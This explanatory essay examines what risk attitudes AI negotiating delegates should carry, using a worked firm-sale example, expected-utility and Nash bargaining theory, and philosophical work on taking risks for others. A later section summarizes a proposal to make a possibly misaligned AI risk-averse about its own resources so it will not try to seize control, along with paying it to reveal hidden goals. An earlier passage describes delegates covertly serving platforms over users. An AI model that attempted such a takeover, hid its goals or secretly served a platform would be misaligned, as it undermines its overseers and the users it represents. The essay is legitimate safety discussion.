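# What risk attitudes AI agents negotiating for humans should be given

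## What an AI delegate decides when it bargains

An AI delegate is a software agent, usually running on a large language model, that negotiates for a person, a firm or a government and may have the power to close the deal. The principal is the party it represents, who bears the result. The counterpart is the other side, either a human or another AI agent. People have long sent lawyers, brokers and envoys to bargain for them, so much of the theory is older than the software. With an AI delegate, though, somebody can set in advance how much risk of failure the negotiator will accept, what split it will treat as fair, and how firmly it will commit itself, and can do so for thousands of negotiations at a time. If nobody sets these traits, the delegate's default behavior will still affect what the principal gets.

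Principals use AI agents for much the same reasons they hire people. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) list cheaper time, greater skill and the wish to hide who is asking. They define a principal as anyone who deploys an agent, which is usually but not always the party who lives with the outcome. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an agent may serve while its user believes it serves only the user. For instance, a platform that earns a fee only on completed sales would like every delegate on it to settle quickly, and a user might never notice that theirs was doing so.

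### One sale, two delegates

The owner of a small firm would sell it for no less than $1.0 million, and a buyer would pay up to $1.1 million. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. Each sends a delegate, and the delegates divide the surplus, which is the $100,000 between the two figures. At a price of $1.03 million, the seller gains $30,000 and the buyer gains $70,000.

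If the delegates reach no agreement, the seller keeps a firm worth $1.0 million to the seller, the buyer keeps the money, and both gain zero. This outcome is the disagreement point. A negotiation that ends there even though some price would have suited both sides is a breakdown. Many failed negotiations are not breakdowns. If the buyer's limit had been $950,000, for example, there would have been no surplus to divide, and both delegates would have been right to leave.

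Reservation values depend on the alternatives. A rival bid of $1.04 million would raise the seller's reservation value to that figure and shrink the surplus to $60,000. The delegate needs to get its principal's reservation value and then respect it, which it may not do. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an experiment with the models of that time in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on a phone and the delegate agreed to pay $900.

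The standard theory of how such a surplus should be divided comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash set both sides' utility at the disagreement point to zero and asked what two highly rational people, equal in bargaining skill and fully informed about each other's preferences, should expect to get. He required that no other deal be better for both, that sides in symmetrical positions get equal amounts, and that removing options the two would not have chosen anyway leave the outcome unchanged. The only deal that meets all these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility. When each side values every extra dollar the same, that deal gives them equal money profits. In the sale, that means a price of $1.05 million, because a 50–50 split of the surplus gives a product of 2,500, while a 30–70 split gives only 2,100.

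In practice, delegates rarely bargain under Nash's conditions. The seller's delegate does not know that the buyer would pay up to $1.1 million, so it has to gamble on a guess.

### What a gamble is worth

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability. An even chance of 100 or 0 has an expected value of 50, but many people would still take a sure 45 instead. Economists describe this preference with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much it matters to the decision-maker. Expected utility is the same weighted average, taken over those numbers: EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … , where each p is a probability and each x an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls maximising expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

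Suppose a decision-maker's utility is the square root of money. The gamble then has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. A sure 25 also has a utility of 5, so 25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount this decision-maker values as much as the gamble. It is half the expected value. A decision-maker is risk-averse if the certainty equivalent is below the expected value, risk-neutral if the two are equal, and risk-seeking if the certainty equivalent is higher.

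The square root has an awkward property for anyone writing instructions. The figure of 25 holds for someone who starts with nothing. Give the same person 1,000 beforehand, apply the square root to total wealth, and the gamble is worth about 49.4. The principal's bank balance would therefore alter how the delegate bargains. Constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, avoids this. Its formula is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

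where w is money and α (alpha), a number above zero, sets the strength of the aversion. In words, α is the rate at which extra dollars lose their value to the decision-maker. Near zero, a dollar matters almost as much as the one before it and the decision-maker is close to risk-neutral. As α grows, large gains add less and less, and avoiding a bad outcome counts for more. For the even chance of 100 or 0, the certainty equivalent is 48.8 when α is 0.001, 38.0 when α is 0.01 and 13.7 when α is 0.05. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies each exponential term by the same constant, which raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that sum, so the value of the gamble itself stays put however rich the principal is.

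Because α has the unit "per dollar", its inverse R = 1/α is an amount of money, called the risk tolerance. *Risk tolerance*, published by Decision Science News, presents the decision analyst Bob Clemen's quick way to estimate it. He asks for the largest x at which a person would accept an even chance of winning x or losing half of x. Under CARA, x is about 0.96 times R, so x itself can serve as an estimate. A seller who would accept at most an even chance of winning $50,000 or losing $25,000 has an R of about $52,000 and an α of about 0.00002.

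The question used to set a delegate's α should involve sums of the size at stake in the negotiation. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Under CARA, refusing the small bet implies an α of about 0.0009 or more. At that α, losing $1,000 lowers utility by more than any gain could raise it, because utility can never rise above 1. An α based on a principal's caution over small bets would therefore make a delegate far too cautious in the sale of a firm.

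Philosophers also dispute whether a curved utility function correctly describes caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two coffee drinkers who both prefer one sure cup to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory has to represent both with the same curve even though their reasons differ, so some philosophers prefer theories with a separate term for attitude to risk. In a single money deal, the two descriptions often lead a delegate to the same choice, and CARA is a workable shorthand.

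### Where the risk comes from when the price is certain

The risk in the sale comes from bargaining, because every demand carries some chance that the other side will walk away. The firm itself is not a gamble, and its price is fixed once the parties sign.

Suppose the seller's delegate can make one final demand. It estimates a 90 percent chance that the buyer's delegate would accept $1.04 million and a 60 percent chance that it would accept $1.07 million. The table shows the value of each demand to the seller, measured as gain over the $1.0 million reservation value.

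| Final demand | Chance of acceptance | Gain if accepted | Expected gain | Certainty equivalent, α = 0.000002 | Certainty equivalent, α = 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.04 million | 90% | $40,000 | $36,000 | $35,900 | $34,200 |
| $1.07 million | 60% | $70,000 | $42,000 | $40,800 | $30,100 |

A risk-neutral delegate and a mildly risk-averse one both demand $1.07 million, while a delegate with an α ten times that of the mildly averse one demands $1.04 million. All three agree on the odds and differ only in how they weigh them. However, misjudging the odds can lead to the same behaviour. If the true chance of acceptance at $1.07 million were 50 percent, that demand would be worth $35,000 on average, and the risk-neutral delegate would have chosen wrongly because it forecast poorly, not because of its attitude to risk.

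### Risk attitude, fairness norm and commitment

Risk attitude, then, governs how much the delegate demands when a higher demand is less likely to succeed.

A fairness norm is a rule for what counts as a proper division, and its effect is easiest to see when no risk remains. Suppose the buyer's delegate makes a last offer of $1.02 million and will certainly leave if the seller's delegate refuses. Accepting brings the seller $20,000 and refusing brings nothing, so no attitude to risk could justify a refusal. A seller's delegate that holds to equal gains may still refuse, because the buyer would keep $80,000. The norm also affects what the delegate proposes. Under equal gains, it would propose $1.05 million. Meeting halfway between the opening bids sounds just as fair, but if those bids are $1.0 million and $1.2 million, the price is $1.1 million and the seller takes the whole surplus.

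Commitment behaviour covers the steps by which a delegate limits its own later choices. Before any offers, the seller's delegate could announce that it will never sell below $1.07 million and make that binding. This may earn the seller $70,000 if the buyer's delegate is still free to move, but if both have committed, the sale may fall through. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* centres on this problem. In one example, one agent commits to demanding 50 percent of a resource and the other to demanding 70 percent, so both fall back on whatever they had planned to do without a deal. In the sale, this would mean that the seller's delegate will not go below $1.05 million, the buyer's will not go above $1.03 million, and a gap of $20,000 destroys a surplus of $100,000. The model leaves out private information, so it shows that bargaining can break down even when each side knows the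 other's limits. Commitments can also be conditional. An agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise insist on no less than half.

An observer can easily confuse these dispositions. A seller's delegate that turns down $1.02 million may be gambling on a better offer, objecting to the split or keeping to an earlier announcement. Changing the circumstances shows which it is. A delegate that was gambling accepts $1.02 million once it knows that no better offer will come. One that wants equal gains still refuses $1.02 million but accepts $1.05 million, while one that has bound itself to $1.07 million refuses both.

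### Where delegates bargain, and when the stakes are high

Consumers in 2026 mostly use AI delegates for shopping, where they buy at posted prices with little haggling. An agent can fill a cart with groceries and pay for them, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), but the retailer decides whether to allow it. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) lists Amazon among the sites that have blocked such agents.

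AI delegates already negotiate terms in procurement. Fortune (2021) reported that Walmart was using software from a start-up, Pactum, for small supplier contracts, the kind that a large company's own negotiators have no time for. Pactum now claims more than 50 large customers and says that one of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and on binding terms. But *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, says that a human expert approves the final agreement at Maersk and that Vodafone's system for maintenance contracts was only semi-autonomous. Requiring a person's approval prevents a delegate from closing a bad deal alone, though it can still lose a deal by asking for too much.

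Other uses are proposals. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first in markets where people already hire intermediaries, such as home sales and job searches. They also imagine an agent that haggles with several car dealers. DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" for any attempt to settle a dispute over resources, and his examples include litigation and diplomacy between national projects to build artificial general intelligence.

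These settings differ most in what a breakdown would do. A negotiation is high-stakes when a breakdown would cause a large loss, be irreversible or harm people outside the deal. The sale of the firm has so far met none of these conditions, since the seller can look for another buyer next month. But if the firm runs out of cash on Friday and would fetch only $300,000 in liquidation, the seller's reservation value drops to $300,000 and the surplus grows to $800,000, all of which a breakdown would destroy. At the same odds as before, demanding $1.07 million brings an average gain of $462,000 over liquidation and demanding $1.04 million brings $666,000, so even the risk-neutral delegate should now make the lower demand. The firm's employees would also lose their jobs in a liquidation, but neither delegate counts that harm in its calculation.

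Nash's paper covers only cases in which neither side can affect the other's well-being without consent, so it does not cover litigation or diplomacy. A plaintiff can go to trial against the defendant's will, and the outside options in DiGiovanni's model include starting a conflict, which could leave both principals far worse off than if they had never negotiated.

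## Whose attitude to risk the delegate should carry

In the sale of the firm, one delegate demanded $1.07 million and a more cautious one demanded $1.04 million, although both used the same odds. Somebody has to decide which delegate the seller gets. The delegate could copy the seller's attitude to risk, be cautious by default, or be risk-neutral for everyone. Alternatively, a developer or regulator could set a range and let sellers choose within it.

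Doctors, trustees and officials already have to decide whose attitude to risk to use when they take risks for other people. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), sorts the answers into three views. On the deferential view, the chooser should use the attitude of the person who bears the result. On the required view, one attitude, such as risk neutrality or strong caution, is right whoever that person is. On the permissive view, the chooser may use any reasonable attitude, including their own.

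In Thoma's example, a patient can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 18. The gamble loses 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient takes it, but a patient who prefers the certain loss is not irrational. Suppose a doctor picks the gamble for that cautious patient, who ends up losing no years. If an attitude to risk is only a way of getting what one wants, the doctor's choice did the patient no harm, but if people also care about the chances themselves, it exposed the patient to a risk the patient wanted to avoid. Thoma finds the case for deferring to the patient's attitude to risk strong if people care about the chances. If they don't, she finds it doubtful, because a cautious person may be happy to have someone more daring act for them.

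### A representative or a tool

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) applies this disagreement to AI agents. They wrote the report for the research group Rethink Priorities with a grant from OpenAI. In its first model, the agent is a proxy that represents its user and should take the risks the user would take. In the second, the agent is an off-the-shelf tool that exists to get good results, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or offers a few versions to choose from, as a pension plan offers a few portfolios. In the report's example, an aggressive portfolio would have returned 10.0 percent a year from 1970 to 2014, with a worst loss of 44.4 percent, while a conservative one would have returned 8.1 percent, with a worst loss of 14.0 percent.

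With a proxy, the developer has to learn the user's attitude to risk accurately, because a delegate that takes risks its user would reject may wrong that user even if the deal succeeds. The user has to know their own attitude well enough to convey it. With a tool, the developer has to test each version before release and publish the results. For AI travel assistants, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. For a negotiating delegate, the developer could report the percentage of negotiations that fail and the average gain when the delegate reaches a deal. The user then picks a version and takes on some responsibility for its risks. A developer that never ran the tests would be negligent, and one that knew of an unreasonable risk and released the delegate anyway would be reckless.

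Asking the user to approve each decision does not settle who is responsible. The report describes a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car alerted its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before impact, and prosecutors charged only the supervisor. A delegate that asks the seller to approve a final demand one minute before the deadline also leaves too little time to judge it properly.

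Even a delegate that acts as a proxy, copying its user's attitude to risk, may need limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven degrees of developer control, from pure deference to the user to a single attitude for all users. One option close to pure deference is for the delegate to copy its user unless the developer considers the user's attitude unreasonable. Such a limit is easiest to defend when outsiders carry part of the risk. A business owner close to bankruptcy may have little left to lose and want to risk the sale of the company for a high price, but the employees would lose their jobs if the sale fell through. The number of delegates matters too, because if many of them take more risk than people usually do, cautious people may have to follow, as careful drivers speed up when everyone else is speeding.

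The proxy model is the better choice when the delegate handles a deal that the principal would otherwise have negotiated in person, because the counterpart treats the delegate's refusals as the principal's own. The delegate needs only a rough copy of the principal's risk attitude. In the sale, the two demands are equally good when the seller's risk aversion, α, is about 0.0000115. A seller who would accept an even chance of winning $84,000 or losing $42,000 has a lower α and should have the delegate that demands $1.07 million.

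### One bet and a hundred

The economist Paul Samuelson discussed a coin flip that wins the bettor $200 or loses them $100. Many people would turn down a single flip, but someone who does may gladly accept 100 of them. Over 100 independent flips, the bettor gains $5,000 on average and has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall, which would take 33 wins or fewer.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, shows that this gap becomes a design problem once one company controls many agents. An artificial agent decides on behalf of some human, but it is often unclear whether that is the individual user or someone who controls many agents at once, such as a designer or regulator. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. In one example, a rescue center can save one person for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma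 considers that neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer deciding 100 such cases at once can expect to save 150 people by gambling every time, compared with 100 by always taking the certain option, and is almost certain to save more people by gambling.

The same thing happens with the sale. Suppose 1,000 sellers, each with a different buyer, face the choice between demanding $1.04 million and $1.07 million, and any buyer who would accept the higher price would also accept the lower. Together, the sellers gain about $42 million if every delegate demands $1.07 million and about $36 million if every delegate demands $1.04 million. The chance that the higher demand brings in less overall is well under one in a million, so to the developer the cautious policy seems to lose about $6 million.

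Each seller has only one firm, though, and the other 999 sales don't affect the odds of theirs. With traffic or pollution, by contrast, everyone may do better if all accept a common rule. A cautious seller gains nothing when the other delegates are bold, and so has no reason of their own to agree to the developer's policy.

Thoma does not claim that either the user's or the designer's attitude to risk should prevail in every case. If agents follow their users, the overall result will almost certainly be worse, and designers must knowingly allow it. If agents follow the designer, a company imposes one attitude to risk even though reasonable people differ, and users live with choices they would not have made. Blame also becomes hard to divide, since it seems unfair to hold users responsible for a gamble that made sense only to the designer. Thoma objects that engineers usually take the designer's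 side without arguing for it, because they build agents to maximize the expected value of a score, which makes the agents risk-neutral about that score.

### Where the total misleads

The developer's argument assumes that the bets are independent, but delegates that run on the same model may share its mistakes. Suppose the model estimates a 60 percent chance that a price of $1.07 million will be accepted, when the true chance is 50 percent. The bolder policy then brings in $35 million, less than the cautious one, and adding more sellers makes the shortfall more certain. In Samuelson's example, even a correlation of 0.1 between any two flips raises the chance of an overall loss from one in 2,300 to roughly one in six.

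It also requires someone who receives the total gain. Under the bolder policy, about 600 sellers gain $70,000 each and 400 get no deal. Under the cautious policy, 900 gain $40,000 each and 100 get no deal. The bolder policy gains $6 million more in total, but none of it goes to the 300 additional sellers who get no deal. A platform could pool the gains and pay every seller about $42,000 whether or not their own firm sold, which would give each of them a share of all 1,000 bets. Without a pool, the developer is averaging gains across people who do not share them.

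A large company that buys from thousands of small suppliers receives the combined result of all its negotiations and can lose one contract without much harm. A nearly risk-neutral delegate suits it, provided the delegate's errors are not all in the same direction. The owner of a single firm is in a different position, as is anyone who could not continue after an early loss. For example, a bettor with only $100 has an even chance of losing the first coin flip and being unable to cover the second. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that automation may make caution less sensible, because a person with an AI agent can make many more decisions of the same kind.

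A CARA delegate values a set of independent bets at the sum of what each is worth alone, so if it refuses Samuelson's bet once, it also refuses a hundred of them. With a risk-aversion coefficient α of 0.01, one flip is worth about −$35.50 to it and a hundred are worth about −$3,550, despite the tiny chance of an overall loss. A company with many contracts has to set α low from the start, because its delegate won't become more willing to take risks as the number of deals grows.

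### When nobody knows the principal's attitude

A principal may never have said anything about risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that anyone choosing for such a person should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable, then switch to the person's own attitude once they know it. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak used this rule as a step in arguing that the interests of worse-off people count for more.

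Buchak's theory is one of those that give attitude to risk a term of its own. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility, p is the chance of the better outcome and r is the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the person is risk-neutral. If r(p) = p², the better outcome counts for less than its probability would suggest. A seller's delegate with r(p) = p² values the $1.04 million demand at 0.81 × $40,000 = $32,400 and the $1.07 million demand at 0.36 × $70,000 = $25,200. It makes the lower demand even though each dollar matters to it as much as the last. This kind of caution also fades with repetition, unlike CARA. The same function puts one of Samuelson's flips at −$25 and a hundred at about $4,150.

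The argument for the rule rests on Buchak's judgment that reasonable people can fault someone for being too bold on their behalf, but not for being too careful. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts do not work. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but would not need permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

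Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that too much caution also has a downside, since an overcautious financial planner reduces a client's chance of high returns. Money the client never gains is worth as much as money the client loses. Anyone who treats losses as worse than missed gains is already risk-averse, so the argument for caution is partly circular.

The reply is stronger for bargaining than for carpools. Broken seatbelts set a possible death against a delay, while the final demand in the sale sets $40,000 against $70,000, and the careful choice costs the seller $6,000 on average. When a breakdown would be ruinous, as for the firm that runs out of cash on Friday, even a risk-neutral delegate makes the lower demand, so Buchak's rule changes nothing. The rule matters when a breakdown would be less serious, and in those cases the developer would be giving up the principal's money on a guess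 about the principal's attitude to risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* also cites Hecht's argument that a risky choice for someone else can be right when it might lift them to a minimally decent life. For example, a seller who owes $1.06 million and will lose their home at any lower price needs a delegate that demands $1.07 million.

In a later conference talk, Buchak (2026) ties the problem to fairness by closely linking a risky choice for one person to the division of benefits among several. Thoma had already questioned an earlier version of this idea, which held that a chooser should look after the worst-off of the people the patient might turn out to be. That reasoning seems to call for caution even when the patient is known to be bold, a case in which Buchak wants the chooser to defer to the patient.

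The way people choose for others does not settle whose attitude to risk a delegate should carry. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020), which found that people's choices for others had relatively little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. In some settings people were more careful for others than for themselves, and in other settings they were bolder. One explanation for the extra care is that causing a bad outcome for somebody else feels worse than causing a good one feels good. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks such feelings can justify caution, because a decision-maker may reasonably refuse to let a disaster happen on their watch. It is hard to see how this would apply to a software delegate, though it might apply to the developer. The findings are also a reason not to train a delegate simply to imitate human agents, since it could pick up whichever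 habit its examples contained.

Evidence about people's own choices is more useful for setting a default. In lottery experiments by Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk-averse, depending on the stakes and conditions. Another 13 to 29 percent were risk-neutral, and the rest sought risk. A mildly cautious default would therefore probably suit more principals than neutrality or the most cautious reasonable attitude. The delegate should drop this default as soon as the principal states a preference.

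### The AI's own money

All of this concerns an AI system's attitude to risk with the principal's money, which is separate from its attitude to risk with any money or computing power it might hold itself. A fund manager, for example, can be careful with personal savings and bold with the fund. The two attitudes are easy to confuse in AI systems because the same CARA formula can describe both.

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for giving an AI CARA over its own resources, as a safeguard in case its goals differ from its developer's and it might try to seize control. Suppose such an AI gives itself a 50 percent chance of success. If it were risk-neutral about resources, its developer would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. Under CARA, utility cannot exceed 1, so the attempt has an expected utility of at most 0.5.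 With an α of 0.01, the AI would slightly prefer a promise of $394 that it thinks has a 51 percent chance of being kept. Imagining the gamble repeated many times would not make the AI any bolder either, which is an advantage here but a drawback in a purchasing delegate.

An AI this cautious might seem useless as a negotiator. Thornley and MacAskill answer that its employer can design its pay so that it acts risk-neutrally with the employer's wealth, as hedge funds do with traders who are careful about their own. The sale shows how this could work. Suppose an AI with an α of 0.01 earns 0.2 percent of the seller's gain. It would receive $80 at a price of $1.04 million and $140 at $1.07 million. Its expected utility is 0.50 from the lower demand and 0.45 from the higher, so it makes the lower one. The seller can correct this by making pay rise faster than the gain:

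pay = −(1/α) × ln(1 − kg)

where g is the seller's gain and k is a small constant. The AI's utility from its pay is then exactly kg, which moves in step with the seller's money. With k at 0.000005, the AI earns about $22 at the lower price and $43 at the higher. Its expected utilities become 0.18 and 0.21, and it demands $1.07 million. A cautious seller could use the same method to pass on their own attitude, by replacing kg with a utility function of their own.

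The method works only if the AI expects to receive the money and the employer can measure the result. Someone selling a firm can easily measure the price it sold for, but a buyer may not find out for years that a delegate has damaged the relationship with a supplier. For work that is hard to judge, Forethought proposes paying later and auditing samples of the work in detail.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter also asked whether the plan would remove early warnings, since a cautious AI would rebel only once nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI that accepts payment to reveal its real goals would give a similar warning without the damage. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* worried that rewarding confessions would encourage AIs to become misaligned so that they could confess. The reply was that the AI is paid first and reveals its goals by how it spends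 the money.

Bribery is a more direct worry for a negotiator, because an AI that cares so much about its first few hundred dollars may be cheap for the counterpart to bribe. Thornley and MacAskill respond that the AI would trust its developer's promise more than a stranger's offer, which might be a test, and that a bigger bribe could not make up for the lack of trust. This response is less reassuring in bargaining, where the counterpart may be a well-known company that can pay at once. A very high α would make things worse, because the AI would prefer a near-certain $10 from stealing to a 51 percent chance of $394 from honest work.

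Training might also fail to keep the two attitudes separate. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that training a model in one area can change its character in others, and list timid and unambitious personalities among the possible results of teaching it caution. A delegate that became timid in general would also be timid with the principal's money, and would settle for $1.04 million when the seller wanted it to hold out for more.

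## How risk aversion changes the deal and the chance of getting one

A cautious delegate usually gets its principal a worse price but closes more deals. Nash's theory of bargaining explains the worse price, but it assumes that the two sides always agree, so predicting how many deals a delegate will lose requires a different kind of model.

### Why the cautious side gets less

Suppose the two sides are dividing a surplus of 100, the counterpart is risk-neutral, and the delegate's utility from a share x is x^ρ. When ρ (rho) is 1, the delegate is risk-neutral too. When ρ is 0.5, its utility is the square root of money, and lower values mean more caution. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility, which here is

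x^ρ × (100 − x)

A slightly larger x raises the first factor at a proportional rate of ρ/x and lowers the second at a rate of 1/(100 − x). The product peaks where the two rates are equal:

ρ/x = 1/(100 − x), which gives x = 100ρ/(1 + ρ)

A risk-neutral delegate gets 50, one with square-root utility gets 33.3, and one with a ρ of 0.25 gets 20. More risk-averse delegates also get less under CARA. In the sale of the firm, with its surplus of $100,000 and a risk-neutral buyer, a seller's delegate with an α of 0.000002 would get about $48,800, and one with an α of 0.00002 would get about $39,600.

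In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result that if one side becomes more risk-averse, the other gets a better deal. In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (2002), Volij and Winter call it one of the most frequently quoted results in the study of bargaining.

Each of the two rates is roughly the chance of losing the whole deal that a side would accept to gain one more unit. At an even split, the risk-neutral side would accept a chance of about 2 percent and the side with square-root utility only 1 percent, so the risk-neutral side can push harder. When the split reaches 66.7 to 33.3, both would accept about 1.5 percent, and neither has the advantage.

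Only some kinds of risk aversion weaken a bargainer. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that the harm comes from aversion to gambles that could end in no deal or in a deal almost as bad. For any bargainer, they can construct another who is more averse to every gamble between reasonably good deals and yet gets better terms against every opponent. Anyone setting a delegate's risk aversion should therefore ask the principal about gambles in which the bad outcome is no deal, because attitudes to gambles between a good price and a slightly better one hardly matter here.

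### One demand and an unknown limit

As Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Nash's conditions rule out breakdown. "Risk aversion" in Nash's theory therefore means that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. An agent that doesn't know the buyer's limit, however, does risk a breakdown.

Suppose the seller's delegate knows only that the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between $1.0 million and $1.1 million. Counting in thousands of dollars above the seller's reservation value, a demand of x succeeds with probability 1 − x/100. A risk-neutral delegate maximizes

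x × (1 − x/100)

and asks for 50. It fails half the time and averages 25. A delegate with square-root utility maximizes √x × (1 − x/100) and asks for 33.3. It fails a third of the time and averages 22.2. Nearly all of these failures are breakdowns, since almost every buyer would have paid something above $1.0 million.

The demands match Nash's shares because, with these odds, the chance of acceptance falls in proportion to what is left for the buyer. Alvin Roth derived Nash's solution in a similar way in 1979, treating each side as one person choosing a demand based on a guess about the other. Rasmusen notes that the two sides' guesses are inconsistent. With the odds above, for instance, two risk-neutral delegates would each ask for 50 and expect to fail half the time, but they would always agree.

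Averaged over all possible limits, the seller loses $2,800 from the more cautious demand, while the buyer's gain rises from $12,500 to $22,200 because more sales go through and the price is lower. Together, the two principals collect $44,400 of a possible $50,000, compared with $37,500 under the risk-neutral demand. A platform or regulator that cares about both sides may therefore want sellers' delegates to be more cautious than a risk-neutral seller would want them to be.

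### Pricing a breakdown

So far a failed negotiation has cost the seller nothing beyond the missed gain. Suppose now that it also costs $60,000, perhaps because a loan falls due or key staff leave. The risk-neutral delegate maximizes

x × (1 − x/100) − 60 × (x/100)

and asks for only 20. It fails one time in five and averages 4. If nobody had told it about the $60,000, it would have asked for 50 and lost the seller $5,000 on average.

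Extra caution can partly hide such an omission. If a delegate with square-root utility is not told about the cost, it asks for 33.3, which brings the seller an average of $2,200 after the cost is counted. Under the same omission, a delegate with a ρ of 0.25 asks for 20, which is the best demand, but only because it is more cautious. It would also ask for 20 in a negotiation where breakdown costs nothing extra, and would average 16 there when it could have averaged 25.

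The loss from a breakdown and the principal's risk aversion are therefore separate settings. The loss depends on the negotiation and can change overnight if a second buyer appears or a lender extends a deadline. Risk aversion depends on the principal and changes much less often. If delegates too often fail to reach a deal when a breakdown means a large loss, the developer should first check whether they have the right figure for that loss, and only then whether α is too low.

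The two settings also reinforce each other, as the demands of three delegates facing the same odds show:

| Seller's delegate | Demand if breakdown costs nothing extra | Demand if breakdown costs $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| α = 0.000002 | $48,800 | $16,900 |
| α = 0.00002 | $39,600 | $0 |

The most cautious of these delegates would offer the firm at $1.0 million, the lowest price the seller would have accepted before the extra cost arose. It treats even a small demand as not worth the added chance of losing $60,000. That may be right for a seller whom the loss would ruin, but it gives away far too much for one who set α by thinking about routine deals.

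### When both sides choose how hard to push

The single demand treats the buyer as a fixed set of odds, but a buyer's delegate also decides how tough to be. In Rasmusen's model, both sides choose a level of toughness at the same time. If they choose t₁ and t₂, the negotiation breaks down with probability (t₁ + t₂)/12. Otherwise the first side gets a share of t₁/(t₁ + t₂), so its average gain is

(1 − (t₁ + t₂)/12) × t₁/(t₁ + t₂)

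Both risk-neutral sides choose a toughness of 3. When they reach a deal, they split the surplus equally, but half of their negotiations break down, so each side averages 25 percent of the surplus. If both chose 1, one negotiation in six would fail and each would average about 42 percent. That outcome wouldn't last, because either side could then average 51 percent by raising its toughness to about 2.5. The split stays equal because a side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to push further.

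The 50 percent failure rate depends on the formula Rasmusen uses. When he makes the risk of breakdown rise more steeply as the sides get tougher, breakdowns fall to 33 percent in one version and 17 percent in another, while the split stays equal. He assumes, without explaining why, that toughness wins a larger share and causes breakdowns. The model is therefore better for comparing delegates than for forecasting how often they will fail.

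Rasmusen then gives the two sides CARA utility and solves for their toughness numerically. His solutions, scaled to the $100,000 surplus in the sale, imply the following results, in which "neutral" means almost risk-neutral:

| Seller's delegate | Buyer's delegate | Chance of breakdown | Seller's share of a deal | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 50% | 50% | $25,000 | $25,000 |
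| α = 0.00002 | Neutral | 44% | 44% | $24,700 | $31,300 |
| α = 0.00002 | α = 0.00002 | 37% | 50% | $31,600 | $31,600 |
| α = 0.00005 | Neutral | 37% | 37% | $23,400 | $39,700 |
| α = 0.00005 | α = 0.00005 | 18% | 50% | $40,800 | $40,800 |

(For the fourth pairing, Rasmusen's own table prints a share of 23 percent, but the toughness levels beside it, 1.64 and 2.79, give 37.)

When the buyer's delegate is neutral, a seller who switches from a neutral delegate to a cautious one (α = 0.00002) gets a smaller share but loses only about $300 on average, because fewer sales fall through. The buyer gains $6,300. The seller's share shrinks because the seller's delegate lowers its toughness from 3 to 2.33, while the buyer's delegate barely changes its toughness, to 2.95. When both delegates are cautious, each principal does better on average than with two neutral ones. A principal might want to send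 a delegate bolder than themselves against a cautious one, which is a question of strategic delegation.

Breakdown may also be temporary. In another version of the model, both sides try again after a failed round. If each side values a gain about 9 percent less for each round it is delayed, they bargain harder than they do when failure is final, and about 77 percent of rounds fail. Each side still averages 38 percent of the surplus, compared with 25 percent when failure is final. A delegate that often walks out may therefore be doing well if talks can resume, and in such a negotiation the penalty it is given for a breakdown should be small.

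### When caution brings better terms

In all of these cases the risk ends once the parties sign. But if the deal itself is risky, caution can get a party better terms. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave one side worse off than no deal would. The more cautious that side is, the better the terms it needs before it will agree.

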